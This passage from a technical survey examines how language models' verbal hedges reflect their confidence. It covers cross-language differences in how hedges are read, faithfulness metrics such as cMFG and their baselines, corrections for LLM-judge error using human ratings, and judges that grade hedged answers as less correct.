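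Three raters are also too few to establish what a phrase means in a language. The German raters called *wahrscheinlich* weak, while the English and French raters called "it is likely" and *c'est probablement* moderate. This difference may come from the raters rather than the words, because Doupnik and Richter's much larger groups of accountants gave *wahrscheinlich* and "probable" similar probabilities.

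### Which answers people relied on

Users might still act on a phrase that the raters thought sounded weak. In Rathi and colleagues' reliance test, 45 bilingual speakers per language each saw the opening words of answers to 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in French, German or Japanese. The researchers left out Mandarin because the models produced so few weak markers in it.

Participants relied on strong markers in 79% of cases in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. The English figure averages all three groups, so part of the gap between Japanese and English comes from comparing different people. When Rathi and colleagues compared the same people's choices in both languages, Japanese speakers still relied more on Japanese markers than on English ones, whether weak, moderate or strong. This may be because phrases such as *da to omou* ("I think it is") are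 so common in Japanese that people don't take them as much of a warning.

Each language had only five strong phrases, so the 79% comes from about 225 choices (45 × 5) and may depend on which phrases the researchers picked. All participants also had to speak both languages at an advanced level. Someone who speaks only Japanese may react differently, and reading in a second language could affect how much a person relies on an answer.

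Rathi and colleagues estimate how often people would rely on a wrong answer with a strong marker by multiplying the reliance rate by the share of strongly marked answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 0.79 × 0.149, or about 12%, in Japanese and 0.66 × 0.113, or about 7%, in English. These figures cover only strongly marked answers, which made up at most 41% of GPT-4o's marked answers in Japanese, so they don't show that Japanese users would rely on more wrong answers overall. The calculation also combines error rates from exam questions with reliance rates from geography questions, and each rate could differ on the other kind of question.

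### An English scale applied to Japanese answers

A scorer calibrated on English readers could misjudge a model that Japanese readers understand well. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in Japanese and its intrinsic confidence averages 0.70. The values below are invented, but they are higher for Japanese readers to match the direction of the reliance results.

| Marker | Answers | Value for English readers | Value for Japanese readers |
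|---|---|---|---|
| weak | 60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| moderate | 30 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| strong | 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Average over all answers | | 0.525 | 0.68 |

On the English scale, the model sounds 0.175 less sure than it is, but for Japanese readers the gap is only 0.02. A developer who trusted the English scale might train the model to hedge less in Japanese, which would make its answers sound too sure to Japanese readers.

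### Chinese prompts and multilingual judges

Models can also interpret a phrase differently in translation. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 17 phrases from the Illinois survey in both English and Chinese. Most of the changes were small, but the median for "we doubt" moved by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 points in GPT-4. One possible cause is that *huáiyí*, a common Chinese verb for "doubt", can also mean "suspect". If the researchers used it, "We doubt it was Paris" could have become "We suspect it was Paris".

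ERNIE-4, a model trained mostly on Chinese text, differed significantly from the survey respondents on 12 of the 17 phrases when prompted in Chinese. But the respondents had rated English phrases, so we can't tell whether ERNIE-4 differs from Chinese readers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 newer models, but only with English words.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that lists of hedges with confidence values are almost non-existent outside English. It names only two exceptions to the field's focus on English: the study by Rathi and colleagues, and *Confidently Wrong* by Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023), an early test of how models express uncertainty.

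LLM judges may not know how hedges work in each language, since their verdicts on other tasks vary across languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) measured whether judges gave consistent verdicts on the same material in different languages. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, but its highest kappa was only 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 for graded scores. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) found similar values, from 0.20 to 0.55 across six datasets, and having the judge combine verdicts from several languages did not reliably raise them.

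Neither study asked the judges to score confidence, so the figures for hedges could be better or worse. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched 650 papers that mention LLM judges and found only 33 that used them as evaluators in multilingual or low-resource settings. Many of the 33 relied on a single judge, and validation against human ratings was often inadequate.

### Profession, status and dialect

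The meaning of a hedge can also vary within one language. American accountants in Doupnik and Richter's study took "remote" to mean a 16% chance on average, while auditors in an earlier study put it at 9%. Duan and colleagues' lexicon lists it at 7%. A scorer built from a general survey may therefore be wrong for professional documents, even English ones.

People tend to hedge more when they address someone of higher status, such as a boss or a teacher. Models do something similar. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes a test in which six commercial models answered the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee answering a boss or a citizen answering a monarch. In strict hierarchies, the models almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. In a neutral setting, most used only one of these or neither. A reader who recognises a hedge as politeness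 may discount it, but a scorer calibrated on neutral answers would count it as doubt.

There is much less evidence on differences between dialects. German, Austrian and Swiss accountants assigned very similar numbers to the same German terms, but only eight of the accountants were Austrian. The comparison also used standard professional vocabulary, so it doesn't show whether, for example, Indian and American readers of English interpret everyday hedges the same way.

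### Translating, rescaling or measuring reliance

The easiest way to score answers in other languages is to translate them into English and use an existing scorer. But the score then measures how sure the translation sounds to English readers, which depends on the translator's choice of words. For example, *kěnéng* could be translated as "likely", "may" or "possible", which have values of about 0.66, 0.50 and 0.46 in Duan and colleagues' lexicon. The Chinese readers' median for *kěnéng* was 0.50, so "may" would give the right score, while "likely" would give one that is 0.16 too high.

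Even a careful translation can get the wrong score from a tool built for English. *Contrastive Pragmatics and Translation* reports that English and German writing differ systematically, and that translations retain some habits of the source language. A translated Japanese answer might likewise keep an "I think" that an English writer would have left out. Translating answers before scoring them is reasonable for finding those that contain a clear hedge, but it works poorly for comparing how sure a model sounds in two languages.

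A separate scale for each language avoids this problem, because native readers rate the original wording. For common phrases, the cost is modest. If answers follow a bell curve, the spread among Harris and colleagues' students implies a standard deviation of about 19 points in China and 10 in Britain. The number of readers needed to estimate a phrase's average to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, is:

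n = (1.96 × standard deviation / 5)²

This gives about 56 readers in China and 16 in Britain, and the same people can rate many phrases. A trained scorer would need more varied data, including whole sentences. Rathi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each rater in each language and took a majority vote. The classifiers matched the agreed category 78% of the time on average, compared with 84% for individual raters.

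Rater selection matters when comparing languages. Rathi and colleagues first tested 15 people per language and kept those whose ratings best matched the researchers' own. This helps exclude careless workers and keep the categories consistent, but it could also exclude attentive people who understand a phrase differently from the researchers. Repeating a few phrases to check each rater's consistency would be safer. Asking raters for the probability that a specific claim is true would also help, because "strong" may mean different things to raters in different countries.

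Measuring reliance shows how a hedge affects users' decisions, which ratings can miss. For example, if Japanese readers rate an answer at 0.50 but rely on it as often as English readers rely on one they rate at 0.70, the ratings alone would understate the Japanese answer's influence. But reliance also depends on the stakes and on how easily people can check the answer, so a reliance rate can't be used as a probability. The method is also too slow to use on every answer and works better as a check on a sample.

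An evaluator who can do only one of these should collect native readers' ratings. Without those ratings, the evaluator can still compare two models in the same language if the models use similar phrases, but can't conclude that a model sounds more confident in Mandarin than in Japanese.

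## How do errors in the confidence score distort honesty evaluations?

Evaluators usually compare a confidence score with the model's intrinsic confidence, or with the share of correct answers, to decide whether the model is honest about what it knows. Errors in the score affect that decision differently depending on whether the judge scores everything too high or too low, deviates randomly from readers' ratings, or is less accurate on one model's wording than on another's.

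### From one answer to a score for a model

For an answer with one claim, Yona and colleagues define faithfulness as one minus the gap between expressed and intrinsic confidence. If "It was Paris" has an expressed confidence of 0.9 and the model's intrinsic confidence is 0.6, faithfulness is 0.7. The mean faithful generation score (MFG) is the average faithfulness over all answers. Yona and colleagues warn that MFG depends heavily on how confident the model is. If every answer sounds completely sure, MFG equals the average intrinsic confidence, so a model can score well by answering easy questions.

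The alternative, conditional MFG (cMFG), sorts the answers into ten groups by intrinsic confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, and so on) and gives each group's average faithfulness equal weight.

Suppose a model always sounds completely sure. Of its 100 answers, 91 have an intrinsic confidence of 0.95, and the other nine are spread across the nine lower confidence groups, one at the midpoint of each. Its MFG is about 0.91, but its cMFG is 0.50 because cMFG weights each group equally, which gives the nine lower-confidence answers nine-tenths of the weight.

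### Scores that are all too high or too low

A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5 if it always sounds completely sure, but most other such models do not. Yona and colleagues nevertheless describe 0.5 as the baseline for such a model, whether it always sounds sure or picks a level at random. Eikema and colleagues call 0.5 the worst case for such a model, and Yona, Geva and Matias repeat in 2026 that 0.5 means wording independent of confidence.

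Suppose a judge gives every answer the same score, d, and the model's intrinsic confidence covers the range from 0 to 1 evenly, which is the situation that cMFG imitates. A share d of the answers have an intrinsic confidence below d, with an average gap of d/2. The remaining 1 − d have a higher one, with an average gap of (1 − d)/2. Therefore:

cMFG = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

| Score given to every answer | cMFG |
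|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |

In every row, the wording gives the reader no information about which answers are doubtful. A model that picks how confident to sound at random, with all levels equally likely, scores 0.67. Random wording scores 0.50 only if it switches between the two extremes. Wording unrelated to intrinsic confidence can therefore score anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75.

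This makes cMFG sensitive to how high a judge's scores generally are. If a model makes only plain statements, an evaluator whose judge scores them 1.0 will report a cMFG of 0.50, and one whose judge scores them 0.8 will report 0.66. The same answers from the same model look a third more faithful with the second judge. A prompt that makes a model add "I think" to everything can produce a similar gain.

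For a better baseline, the evaluator can randomly reassign the expressed confidence scores among the answers, recalculate cMFG, and average the results over many repetitions. This average shows what the model would score if it used the same mix of wording without regard to its confidence. Only the difference between the real score and this average is evidence that the model hedges more when it is less confident.

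### Models that are rarely unsure

Some models never have low intrinsic confidence on a given dataset, which leaves some of the ten groups empty. Gani and colleagues point out that the score then depends on how the evaluator treats the empty groups. For example, if each empty group counts as 0.5, a perfectly faithful model whose confidence stays between 0.6 and 1.0 has four groups at 1.0 and six at 0.5, so its cMFG is only 0.70.

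The proposed width-weighted version avoids this. It puts the same number of answers in each group, weights each group by how much of the confidence scale it covers, and ignores the parts of the scale that the model never uses. The table compares the two versions for three models whose intrinsic confidence is spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0.

| Expressed confidence | cMFG, empty groups at 0.5 | Width-weighted cMFG |
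|---|---|---|
| matches intrinsic confidence | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| always 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| always 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The new version gives the faithful model its full score, but it also raises the scores of the uninformative ones. Neither column has a baseline of 0.5, and a score of 0.80 could be excellent or worthless depending on the model's range of confidence. The shuffled baseline works for both versions because it uses the model's actual range.

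### Random errors

Random errors cancel out when an evaluator averages the confidence scores, but not always when it averages faithfulness, because the faithfulness formula uses only the size of the gap and not its sign. If an answer is perfectly faithful, an error in either direction lowers its faithfulness score. If the true gap is large, an error is about as likely to shrink it as to widen it, so the average hardly changes.

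The table shows the effect on two models when the judge's errors follow a bell curve. One model is perfectly faithful, and the other always conveys a confidence of 0.5. For simplicity, the calculation lets scores go slightly below 0 or above 1.

| Standard deviation of the judge's errors | Faithful model | Model that always conveys 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

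The faithful model scores about the same with the noisiest judge as the uninformative model does with a perfect judge. Scoring more answers would make these figures more precise but no closer to the true values.

Errors in intrinsic confidence distort honesty evaluations in the same way. If a model gives a consistent answer half the time, an estimate from 20 repetitions has a standard deviation of about 0.11, and one from 10 repetitions about 0.16.

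Random errors also shrink correlations. If the judge's errors are unrelated to intrinsic confidence, the correlation an evaluator observes is:

observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between judge and readers

Suppose the confidence readers perceive has a correlation of 0.6 with a model's intrinsic confidence. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.67 with readers' perceptions, about the level of the two-step prompt on short answers, the measured correlation would fall to 0.40. With the older one-step prompt, whose correlation with readers is 0.21, it would fall to 0.13, and an evaluator would probably conclude that the model's hedges are almost meaningless.

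### Errors that depend on a model's style

The errors discussed so far make models look better or worse than they are. An error can also rank models in the wrong order if it affects one model's wording more than another's. In the invented example below, two models each have an intrinsic confidence of 0.9 in half their answers. They state these answers plainly, and readers and the judge both score the wording 0.9. For the other half, intrinsic confidence is 0.5 and the models hedge in different ways.

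| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording when unsure | "It was probably Paris." | "Paris, unless I'm mixing him up with someone." |
| Readers' score for that wording | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Judge's score for that wording | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Average faithfulness, from readers | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| Average faithfulness, from the judge | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The judge detects "probably" but misses the conversational hedge, so it ranks the less faithful model first. Scoring more answers would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking, because the judge would repeat the error in each one.

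A model that follows the hedging prompt from Liu and colleagues that lists the survey phrases will often hedge in words their judge has been shown how to score. This gives it an advantage over a model that expresses doubt in its own words, even if people understand both equally well.

### Faithfulness results from 2024 to 2026

The table lists the main results. Gani and colleagues' scores use the width-weighted version, so they are not comparable with the others.

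| Study | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues | standard prompt | 0.52–0.57 |
| Yona and colleagues | told to hedge when unsure | 0.51–0.70 |
| Liu and colleagues | standard prompt, average of ten datasets | 0.36–0.54 |
| Liu and colleagues | best prompt for each dataset, average of ten | 0.50–0.62 |
| Eikema and colleagues | standard prompt | 0.52–0.53 |
| Eikema and colleagues | fine-tuned, hedges woven into the answer | 0.71–0.79 |
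| Gani and colleagues | written reasoning, average of five datasets | 0.66–0.78 |

The scores in the first row are reliable. The models never hedged under the standard prompt, so measuring their confidence did not require interpreting subtle hedges, and the scores are close to what the formula gives for a model that always sounds sure. They are slightly above 0.50, perhaps because 20 repetitions allow only a limited set of confidence values. Values such as 0.15 and 0.20 both lie in the upper half of the group from 0.1 to 0.2, which would raise the score to about 0.52.

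Google's Gemini Ultra has the highest score in the second row, 0.70 on PopQA. A model that always conveyed a confidence of 0.72 would score as high, and Yona and colleagues' plot of the results shows only a weak relationship between wording and confidence. When they added example answers to the prompt, Gemini Ultra's score fell to 0.53.

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets. Even with the best prompt for each dataset, no score exceeded 0.72, a level that uninformative wording can reach. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results also slightly inflates the scores. The correlation between average expressed and average intrinsic confidence across datasets and prompts is better evidence. It was between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models. The judge's random errors would have moved these correlations closer to zero, but if the judge was as accurate as in its validation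 tests, the true correlations would still be low.

The lowest scores in that study may instead come from counting empty groups as 0. Liu and colleagues interpret scores below 0.5 as worse than random wording, and about a third of the 160 scores under the standard prompt are below 0.45. But the researchers also report that models often gave no sign of uncertainty, and a model that always sounds sure cannot score below 0.45 if all ten groups contain answers. Filling empty groups with 0.5 would not produce scores such as 0.13 either, but counting them as 0 would. A model that was confident and sounded confident in every answer would then fill one group and score about 0.10. This would explain why Tulu 3 70B, an open model, scored 0.13 on MMLU and 0.17 on SciQ but 0.54 on SelfAware, which includes unanswerable questions. The same rule could also explain why two methods for improving ordinary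 calibration cut cMFG to between 0.10 and 0.29.

Eikema and colleagues' fine-tuned models are the only ones in the table to clearly exceed 0.75 on the standard measure. The researchers sampled a model's answers, added a hedge to each according to how often the samples agreed, and trained the model on the hedged answers. They report how often the fine-tuned OLMo 2 13B used each hedge on PopQA, which allows a rough estimate of the shuffled baseline. If each hedge's confidence score is the middle of its assigned range, the same mix of hedges in random order would give a cMFG of about 0.63. The model scored 0.78, so much of its hedging matched how often its sampled answers agreed.

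That score measures agreement with the researchers' table of hedges, though, and readers may understand the hedges differently. About 54% of the model's answers were worded as "impossible" or "almost impossible". For example, the model wrote that it is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed *Two of Us*. The model is offering Michell as its answer with very low confidence, but most readers would take the sentence as a denial. The formula rewards this wording because the low expressed confidence matches the model's low intrinsic confidence.

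*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage method. The first stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely, to train a model to state its confidence in each sentence faithfully as a number. In the second stage, another model turns the numbers into hedges. During the first stage, the model also predicts how faithful its own numbers are, and good predictions increase the reward for answers whose faithfulness is above average. This improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. Errors in reading hedges cannot affect the first stage, because it compares numbers directly, but they can still affect the evaluation of the final text.

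### Written reasoning and three kinds of intrinsic confidence

For reasoning models, estimates of intrinsic confidence are as uncertain as estimates of expressed confidence. Gani and colleagues estimated intrinsic confidence in three ways for the same written reasoning. The table shows the average faithfulness scores of two models. It also shows the correlation between wording and confidence for individual reasoning steps, averaged over models, prompts and datasets.

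| Estimate of intrinsic confidence | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states and word probabilities | 0.771 | 0.734 | 0.210 |
| Probabilities of candidate next words | 0.784 | 0.759 | 0.445 |
| Resampling | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.163 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B is the more faithful model by the first two estimates and the less faithful one by the third. The resampling row also confirms that a model can get a respectable faithfulness score even when its wording is almost unrelated to its confidence. For whole reasoning traces, the correlation between wording and confidence was only 0.104, yet both models scored about 0.67.

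The level of the second estimate depends partly on the choice of scale. The raw number has no upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8, which suited the range they observed, and cap the result at 1. Dividing by 10 instead would lower QwQ-32B's average confidence on HLE from 0.61 to about 0.49. This would change the gap between confidence and wording even though the model and its text were the same. The correlation between confidence and wording would stay nearly the same, which is a good reason to report it next to the faithfulness score.

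Gani and colleagues also conclude that training a model to reason at length makes it less faithful. They compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long reasoning traces. The table shows the results they got with the hidden-state estimate on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

| Model | Expressed confidence | Intrinsic confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.821 |
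| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to reason | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to reason | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.642 |

The faithfulness scores mostly follow the difference between how confident a model's text sounds on average and its average intrinsic confidence. Both averages are high for the ordinary Qwen model, so it scores 0.884 whether or not its few hedges are well placed. After training, the models' text contains more second-guessing, while their intrinsic confidence stays high. How far faithfulness appears to fall depends on the score the judge gives to phrases such as "Wait, maybe I should check", and nobody has compared those scores with human ratings. If readers took such phrases as ordinary working rather than doubt, most of the apparent decline could disappear.

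A recent result from Liu and Cohan does not depend on a judge's reading of hedges. They measured how much a model's average intrinsic confidence varied from hedge to hedge within a dataset. The standard deviation was between 8% and 29% of the mean, depending on the model, although the confidence of individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1. Models evidently use different hedges at similar levels of confidence. This supports the conclusion that their hedges are poor signals of confidence, even if the exact cMFG scores are unreliable.

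### What 467 people heard in GPT's explanations

Ghafouri and colleagues are unusual in comparing intrinsic confidence with both machine scores and human ratings of the same texts. They had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true and explain its verdicts. GPT-4o then wrote a more assertive and a less assertive version of each explanation, and 467 people in the United States rated four explanations each. They measured intrinsic confidence as the model's self-reported certainty, adjusted against known answers.

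| Comparison | Spearman correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Machine score and human rating | 0.593 | below 0.001 |
| Intrinsic certainty and machine score | 0.054 | 0.40 |
| Intrinsic certainty and human rating | 0.145 | 0.023 |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no real relationship. An evaluator using only machine scores would find no sign that the wording reflects the model's certainty, but the human ratings show a weak relationship that is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Random scoring errors could explain the difference, since they would reduce the correlation from 0.145 to about 0.09 (0.145 × 0.593). The p-values imply a sample of roughly 245 texts, which is too small to distinguish 0.05 from 0.09.

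Even the human figure probably understates how well the model's own wording reflects its certainty, because two of every three versions were rewrites in which GPT-4o changed the assertiveness on request, regardless of how certain GPT-4 had been. For the middle level of assertiveness, which should correspond to the original explanations, the correlation with human ratings was 0.194. In a separate, larger comparison without the survey, machine scores had a correlation of 0.3 with intrinsic certainty.

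The certainty scale may be an even bigger problem. In one appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues define certainty as the predicted probability that the statement is true, and in another they treat the middle of the scale as where the model is most likely to be undecided. A model that is sure a statement is false would then have a certainty near 0, but its explanation should be as assertive as one for a statement it is sure is true. For a perfectly faithful model, a plot of assertiveness against certainty would therefore be U-shaped, with a correlation near zero. If the survey analysis used this scale, the low correlations are weak evidence about faithfulness. Measuring certainty as the distance from the middle of the scale would solve the problem.

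### Does asking a model to hedge help?

Yona and colleagues found that prompting does little to make hedges faithful, while Tao and colleagues found that a carefully designed prompt makes hedges about as useful as other confidence measures. The prompts are similar, since Tao and colleagues followed the earlier study in telling models to hedge when uncertain, but the studies differ in almost everything else.

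| | Yona and colleagues | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed confidence compared with | repeated answers | correctness |
| Measure | cMFG | calibration error and AUROC |
| Scorer | Gemini Ultra as judge | small model trained on ratings |
| Models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, first Gemini models | mostly 2025 models, including GPT-5 |

The first difference alone could produce opposite results, because hedging a wrong answer that the model repeats consistently improves calibration but reduces faithfulness.

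Calibration error also improves when a model hedges every answer, even though this does not separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5-mini answers about 20% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so its calibration error would be 0.70 if every answer scored 0.9 and 0.40 if every answer scored 0.6. Such uniform hedging could account for part of the improvement for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, whose calibration error on SimpleQA fell from 0.54 to 0.20 with the hedging prompt.

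AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so hedging everything equally would not improve it. It rose on SimpleQA for all 11 models that Tao and colleagues tested. The average gain was 0.12, with 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4 but only 0.02 for GPT-5. Some of this may come from refusals, which Tao and colleagues counted as zero confidence when computing AUROC and which became more common with the hedging prompt in Yona and colleagues' study. Still, the consistent gains suggest that prompting helped these models hedge answers that were more likely to be wrong.

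Yona and colleagues' results are less negative than their conclusion suggests. The basic hedging prompt raised cMFG by an average of 0.03 over ten combinations of model and dataset, and by 0.16 for Gemini Ultra on PopQA. If their judge's scores were as noisy as the later test of its prompt implies, the noise would have hidden much of any improvement in where the models hedged. Their models were also older and may have been worse at following the instruction. Scoring one set of answers from current models with both measures and the same scorer would show how much each difference matters.

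### Correcting the score with human ratings

An evaluator can remove much of the judge's error by having people rate a random sample of the answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference. This method takes the judge's average over many answers and subtracts the judge's average error on the sample. The paper deals with yes-or-no labels, but the same subtraction works for numerical scores.

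For faithfulness, the evaluator should correct the gap and not the confidence score, because errors in the score do not pass straight through to the gap. Suppose the judge has scored 1,000 answers, and people have rated 100 others from the same model and the same kinds of questions:

1. According to the judge, the average gap between expressed and intrinsic confidence in the 1,000 answers is 0.30, so faithfulness appears to be 0.70.
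2. In the 100 rated answers, the average gap is 0.31 with the judge's scores and 0.22 with the human ratings. The judge overstates the gap by 0.09.
3. The corrected gap is 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21, and the corrected faithfulness is 0.79.

The uncertainty comes from both sets of answers. If the judge's gaps have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the differences between judge-based and human-based gaps have one of 0.15, then:

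standard error = √(0.20²/1,000 + 0.15²/100) ≈ 0.016

The 95% confidence interval is about 0.76 to 0.82, which excludes the original 0.70. If the gaps for the 100 human-rated answers also have a standard deviation of 0.20, using those answers alone would give an interval of about plus or minus 0.04 instead of 0.03. Most of the precision therefore comes from the human ratings, though the judge adds some and would add more if it agreed more closely with people.

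Each human rating should average enough readers, because scatter among readers widens the gap just as scatter in the judge's scores does. If individual readers have a standard deviation of 0.15, an average of three readers has one of about 0.09, which would lower a perfectly faithful model's score to roughly 0.93. With ten readers, the score would be about 0.96. The evaluator could also use squared gaps, where the bias is easy to subtract because it equals the variance among readers divided by the number of readers.

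Each of the ten confidence groups counts for a tenth of cMFG, so correcting the score requires a sample with enough answers from every group. If 900 of the 1,000 answers are in the highest group, a random sample of 100 will include about 90 from that group and perhaps one from each of the others. It is better to sample equally from all ten groups, correct each group's average separately, and then combine the averages.

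When the judge only decides whether an answer contains a hedge, the evaluator can use the judge's two error rates to correct the measured share of hedged answers. Suppose the judge detects 80% of hedged answers and wrongly flags 10% of unhedged ones. If a share θ of the answers are hedged, the judge will flag 0.8θ + 0.1(1 − θ) of all answers. If it flags 17%, then θ = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, so 10% are hedged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals for bias-corrected estimates and shows that carefully choosing how many human labels to collect for each type of response makes the intervals narrower.

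To compare models, the evaluator needs a separate human-rated sample for each. In the earlier example, the judge scored Model A correctly at 0.90 but gave Model B 0.80 instead of 0.975. A correction shared by both models would add the average error, 0.0875, to each score. Model A would rise to about 0.99 and Model B to about 0.89, so they would still be in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the main risk of shared corrections. It also warns that small samples make corrected estimates unstable, and that even a separate correction can fail if the rated answers differ from those in the evaluation. The paper's checks can show when a judge is too inaccurate to compare two models, but the evaluator then needs a better judge or more human ratings to fix the comparison.

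## Are hedged answers graded as less correct?

Honesty evaluations that measure calibration need a correctness grade for each answer as well as a confidence score. An LLM judge usually provides the grade by comparing the answer with a reference answer. "It was Paris" and "It was probably Paris" name the same city, so they should get the same grade. If the hedge makes the judge more likely to fail the answer, a model that hedges scores lower on accuracy because of its wording.

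Such a bias would also distort measures of how well a model hedges. Suppose a model gives 60 plain answers, of which 45 are right, and 40 hedged answers, of which 20 are right. Its accuracy is 65%, and its AUROC is 0.63. If the judge marks five of the 20 right hedged answers as wrong, accuracy drops to 60%, but AUROC rises to 0.69 because hedged answers now appear wrong more often. The bias would therefore understate the model's accuracy and overstate how well it hedges.

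### EMBER

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark for testing judges for this bias. Its question-answering part contains 2,000 answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o added a booster or a hedge to each answer without changing its content, and the researchers checked the results. The judges received the question, the reference answer and one version of the answer, and graded that version as correct or incorrect.

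The table shows the share of GPT-4's 844 right answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Plain | With a booster | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |

The GPT-4 Turbo row above is based on the paper's separate results for the two question sets. It differs from the paper's main table, which appears to swap that judge's results for right and wrong answers. The paper describes GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that favoured marked answers, but the row above follows the same pattern as the other judges.

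Hedges also made most judges reject more wrong answers. Llama 3 8B rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 87.2% when they were hedged. Hedging evidently made this judge more likely to reject any answer, right or wrong.

People showed no such bias. Three people graded 100 plain answers, three others graded the versions with boosters, and three more graded the versions with hedges. Their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain answers, 87.3% with boosters and 87.0% with hedges. A sample this size could miss a drop of about five points, but it would easily have revealed one like Llama 3 8B's, whose accuracy on all of GPT-4's answers, right and wrong, fell from about 87% to 54%.

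EMBER also has 823 instruction-following items, in which the judge sees a right and a wrong response and must pick the right one. With no markers, Llama 3 8B picked correctly 77.0% of the time, Llama 3 70B 88.5% and GPT-4o 93.3%. When only the right response contained a hedge, the figures fell to 46.8%, 72.0% and 88.3%. The 70B model was much less reliable at comparing two responses than at grading one, while GPT-4o was more reliable at comparing.

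Changing the judge's prompt did not solve the problem. Asking Llama 3 70B to reason before grading a single answer increased its drop on right answers from 3.0 to 13.6 points, although the same instruction reduced its drop on pairs from 16.5 to 7.7. All five judges are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how a current judge would behave.

### The same test in four languages

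In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) ran a similar test in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English), with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In a pilot with 80 answers to five questions, the judge accepted 19 of 20 correct assertive answers (95%) but only 12 of 20 correct hedged ones (60%). The apparent bias is large, but its size is uncertain with so few answers.

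They examined the errors and found that some sentence templates were unnatural or ambiguous, particularly in Hindi. They rewrote the templates and expanded the test to 320 questions. Each question had a right and a wrong answer, each written in an assertive and a hedged version in all four languages, for a total of 5,120 items. The judge now accepted 99.84% of the right assertive answers and 99.92% of the right hedged ones. Because the questions changed along with the templates, it's unclear how much of the original gap came from the faulty wording.

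They also had the judge compare pairs of answers and choose the more correct one or declare a tie.

| Pair | Assertive answer chosen | Hedged answer chosen | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged right, assertive wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge almost never let tone override correctness, but it used tone to choose between equally correct answers. It could have declared ties, as it did for most pairs of wrong answers. Datta and Baitalik didn't ask people to make the same comparisons, so we don't know whether human graders would have declared more ties or also preferred the plain answer.

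### Why the results differ

Datta and Baitalik found no penalty for hedges in single answers, and the strength of their judge cannot explain this. They used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o. In EMBER, GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct answers fell by 19 points when the answers contained hedges, a larger drop than Llama 3 70B's.

The choice of hedges is a more likely explanation. Datta and Baitalik put mild phrases such as "I think" or "probably" at the start of a short sentence. EMBER took its hedges from a list of phrases that models often produce, and many of these hedges are much stronger. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "I don't know" make up 14.7% of EMBER's hedges, and "seems unlikely" another 6.7%. An answer that begins "I don't know" and then names the right person resembles a refusal, and if the right answer is Paris, "It seems unlikely that it was Paris" denies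 it.

If GPT-4o had rejected every answer with one of these three phrases and treated the rest normally, its acceptance rate would have fallen from 92.7% to about 73%, close to the 73.7% observed. Lee, Hwang and colleagues do not report results for each phrase, so this is only a possibility. It also can't be the whole explanation, because the same mix of hedges lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate for New Bing's answers by only 6.6 points.

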